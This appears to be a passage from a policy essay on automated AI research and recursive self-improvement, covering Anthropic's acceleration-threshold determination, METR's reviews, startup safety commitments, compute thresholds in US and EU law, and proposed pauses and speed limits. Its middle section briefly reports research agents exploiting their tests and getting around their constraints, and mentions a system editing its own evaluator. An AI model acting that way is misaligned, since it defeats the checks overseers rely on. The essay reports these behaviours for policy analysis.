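On 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently" meet its threshold, and eight days later it said that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the second, it added that this had already happened. In the third, from 10 November, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold".

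Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". Under the policy, the pace has doubled if Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it would in two years at the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the gain, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

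Acting on expectations makes sense because the research behind a better benchmark score is already finished when the score comes out. But a decision based on expectations is hard to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

METR had also reviewed the research-automation sections of Anthropic's two risk reports. In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November, Anthropic expected something very close to this.

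In its 186-page August risk report, Anthropic still called the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

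Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold of 2 had not been crossed in July. Cotra (2026), an AI forecaster who works at METR but was giving her own view, read METR's November assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to show whether the threshold was crossed, since the uncertainty in METR's later estimate for October was many times larger. A policy that depends on such a ratio should specify how likely a crossing must be before the company acts.

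Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by both staff and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic alignment tests and risk reports with outside review. These measures are useful, but they don't include stopping development. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on the company's news or policy pages, so anyone not following the share offering could easily have missed it.

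### What the new companies have published

Recursive's published commitments are much more general. The company promises on its home page, "Throughout, we will prioritize safety." Clune adds that the company will scale up its safety efforts as the technology becomes more powerful. Neither text specifies a capability that would make the company stop, a share of staff or compute for safety work, or an outside body that could check compliance.

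Recursive had fewer than 30 employees at launch, too few to write hundreds of pages of risk reports. But it had $650 million and an unusually ambitious goal, and it could write a two-page policy with little effort.

The other new firms have mostly published findings instead of commitments. Weco measured how often its research agents exploited their tests, and Sakana reported that some of its agents found ways around their constraints. These findings are more informative than a promise to be careful, but they don't oblige either company to act if the problem gets worse.

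Thresholds copied from the large laboratories would be a poor fit for Recursive, because its research system can run on other companies' models. Recursive could instead promise to keep the system from editing its own evaluator, to require a person's approval before an automated search gets more compute, and to tell an outside body if the system becomes measurably better at improving itself. Repeating Weco's ignition test with enough runs would show whether the system had improved in this way.

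Model suppliers could impose some limits, as Anthropic already does by restricting what Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. But a company that dislikes such limits can switch to a model with public weights, so supplier limits are a weak substitute for the company's own rules.

### Whether the law reaches them

Whether the main laws on advanced AI apply to a company depends on how much compute it uses to train a model and, in the United States, on its revenue. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

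| Law | Compute used to train a model | Annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the full duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Over about 10^23 operations | No test |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations | No test |

In California, a company above both thresholds must publish how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally. Companies above only the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The EU treats its 10^23 figure as a guideline, but presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic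 risk.

Flint is far below most of these lines. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Flint has 2.5 billion active parameters. If Recursive trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × 2.5 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 operations.

Flint's training compute was about 1/330 of the threshold in the American laws and 1/33 of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, Recursive would have had to train Flint on nearly seven quadrillion tokens. Flint exceeds the EU's lower threshold, so Recursive may have to publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy, unless the model counts as too specialised to be general-purpose. The EU's AI Act exempts free, open models from some of the other paperwork.

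Recursive had no product at launch, so it is probably also far below the revenue threshold. The $650 million it raised from investors doesn't count as revenue.

Exempting a laptop coding model from rules about catastrophes is reasonable. The Eureka Machine that helped build it is a harder case, because the compute thresholds apply to single models and a research system may train thousands of small ones. Recursive's $410 million cloud contract would buy about 2.4 × 10^26 operations if a chip costs $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A single training run of that size would exceed the American threshold. Dividing the same compute equally among 10,000 experiments would give each 2.4 × 10^22 operations, and no model would exceed any threshold in the table.

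EU law generally excludes research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. California's law covers internal use, but only companies with large revenues must publish how they manage it. A well-funded startup could therefore automate a great deal of AI research before either law required it to disclose much about the process.

Success at RSI would weaken the compute tests further. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the requirement would fall to 10^24 in two years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover many ordinary models too.

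A law could instead use autonomy as its criterion, for example by covering any system that changes AI training code without human approval. But that would include a student who leaves Karpathy's autoresearch running overnight on one GPU. Adding a threshold for the total compute a company uses for automated research would catch fewer harmless cases. It would also address Ball's concern, since most people who use AI in research would be far below the threshold.

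### Pauses and speed limits

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026. In September, OpenAI went beyond its August pause and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others.

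This is more than some observers expected. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Zvi Mowshowitz read the first version of the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not pace itself alone, apart from admitting evaluators, and that its core business plan was to achieve RSI. The six-week delay is some evidence against both views. But Amodei describes these steps as experiments, and six weeks is a short delay compared with the years of progress he expects AI to deliver.

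Anthropic CEO Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

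In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait for each generation of Claude hopelessly inadequate. If AI reached a dangerous level after six more generations, he calculates, the waits would add only 84 days in total. He compares the industry to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the driver should stop, not slow down.

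The real delay would be even shorter, because the company could keep using its previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a 14-day wait sets research back by about two days of work at the new pace, and a 90-day wait by 15. If the new model doubles the pace, the setbacks are seven and 45 days. This is sensible, because the rule barely affects ordinary improvements and slows the company most when a model would speed up research dramatically.

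The length of the wait also determines what people can do in that time. METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. The exemption for safety work could be a loophole because, as Ball notes, research on alignment and on the inner workings of models can also make models more capable.

Amodei's other four proposals are risk assessments when a company starts training a model or using it internally, mandatory tests with a power to block unsafe models, outside evaluators with the kind of access employees have, and capability thresholds that a company may pass only if its safety has improved to match. He doesn't give values for the thresholds. He would apply the law only to frontier companies, so Recursive would probably be exempt unless lawmakers defined "frontier" by the kind of research a company does.

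Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it would constrain companies much. He says a company could easily write a risk report that meets the legal requirements while revealing little. He also says evaluators already inside the laboratories are not getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said those limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would focus the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models.

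They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It equals *e* raised to the average loss per token, so the speedrun's target loss of 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. OpenAI published its own models' progress on this measure as a first step.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 500, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Measuring loss per byte, as autoresearch does, would remove this difference, but the companies would still have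 to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It wouldn't capture gains from better harnesses either. A limit based mainly on perplexity would have missed all the progress made by AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine, because their models never changed.
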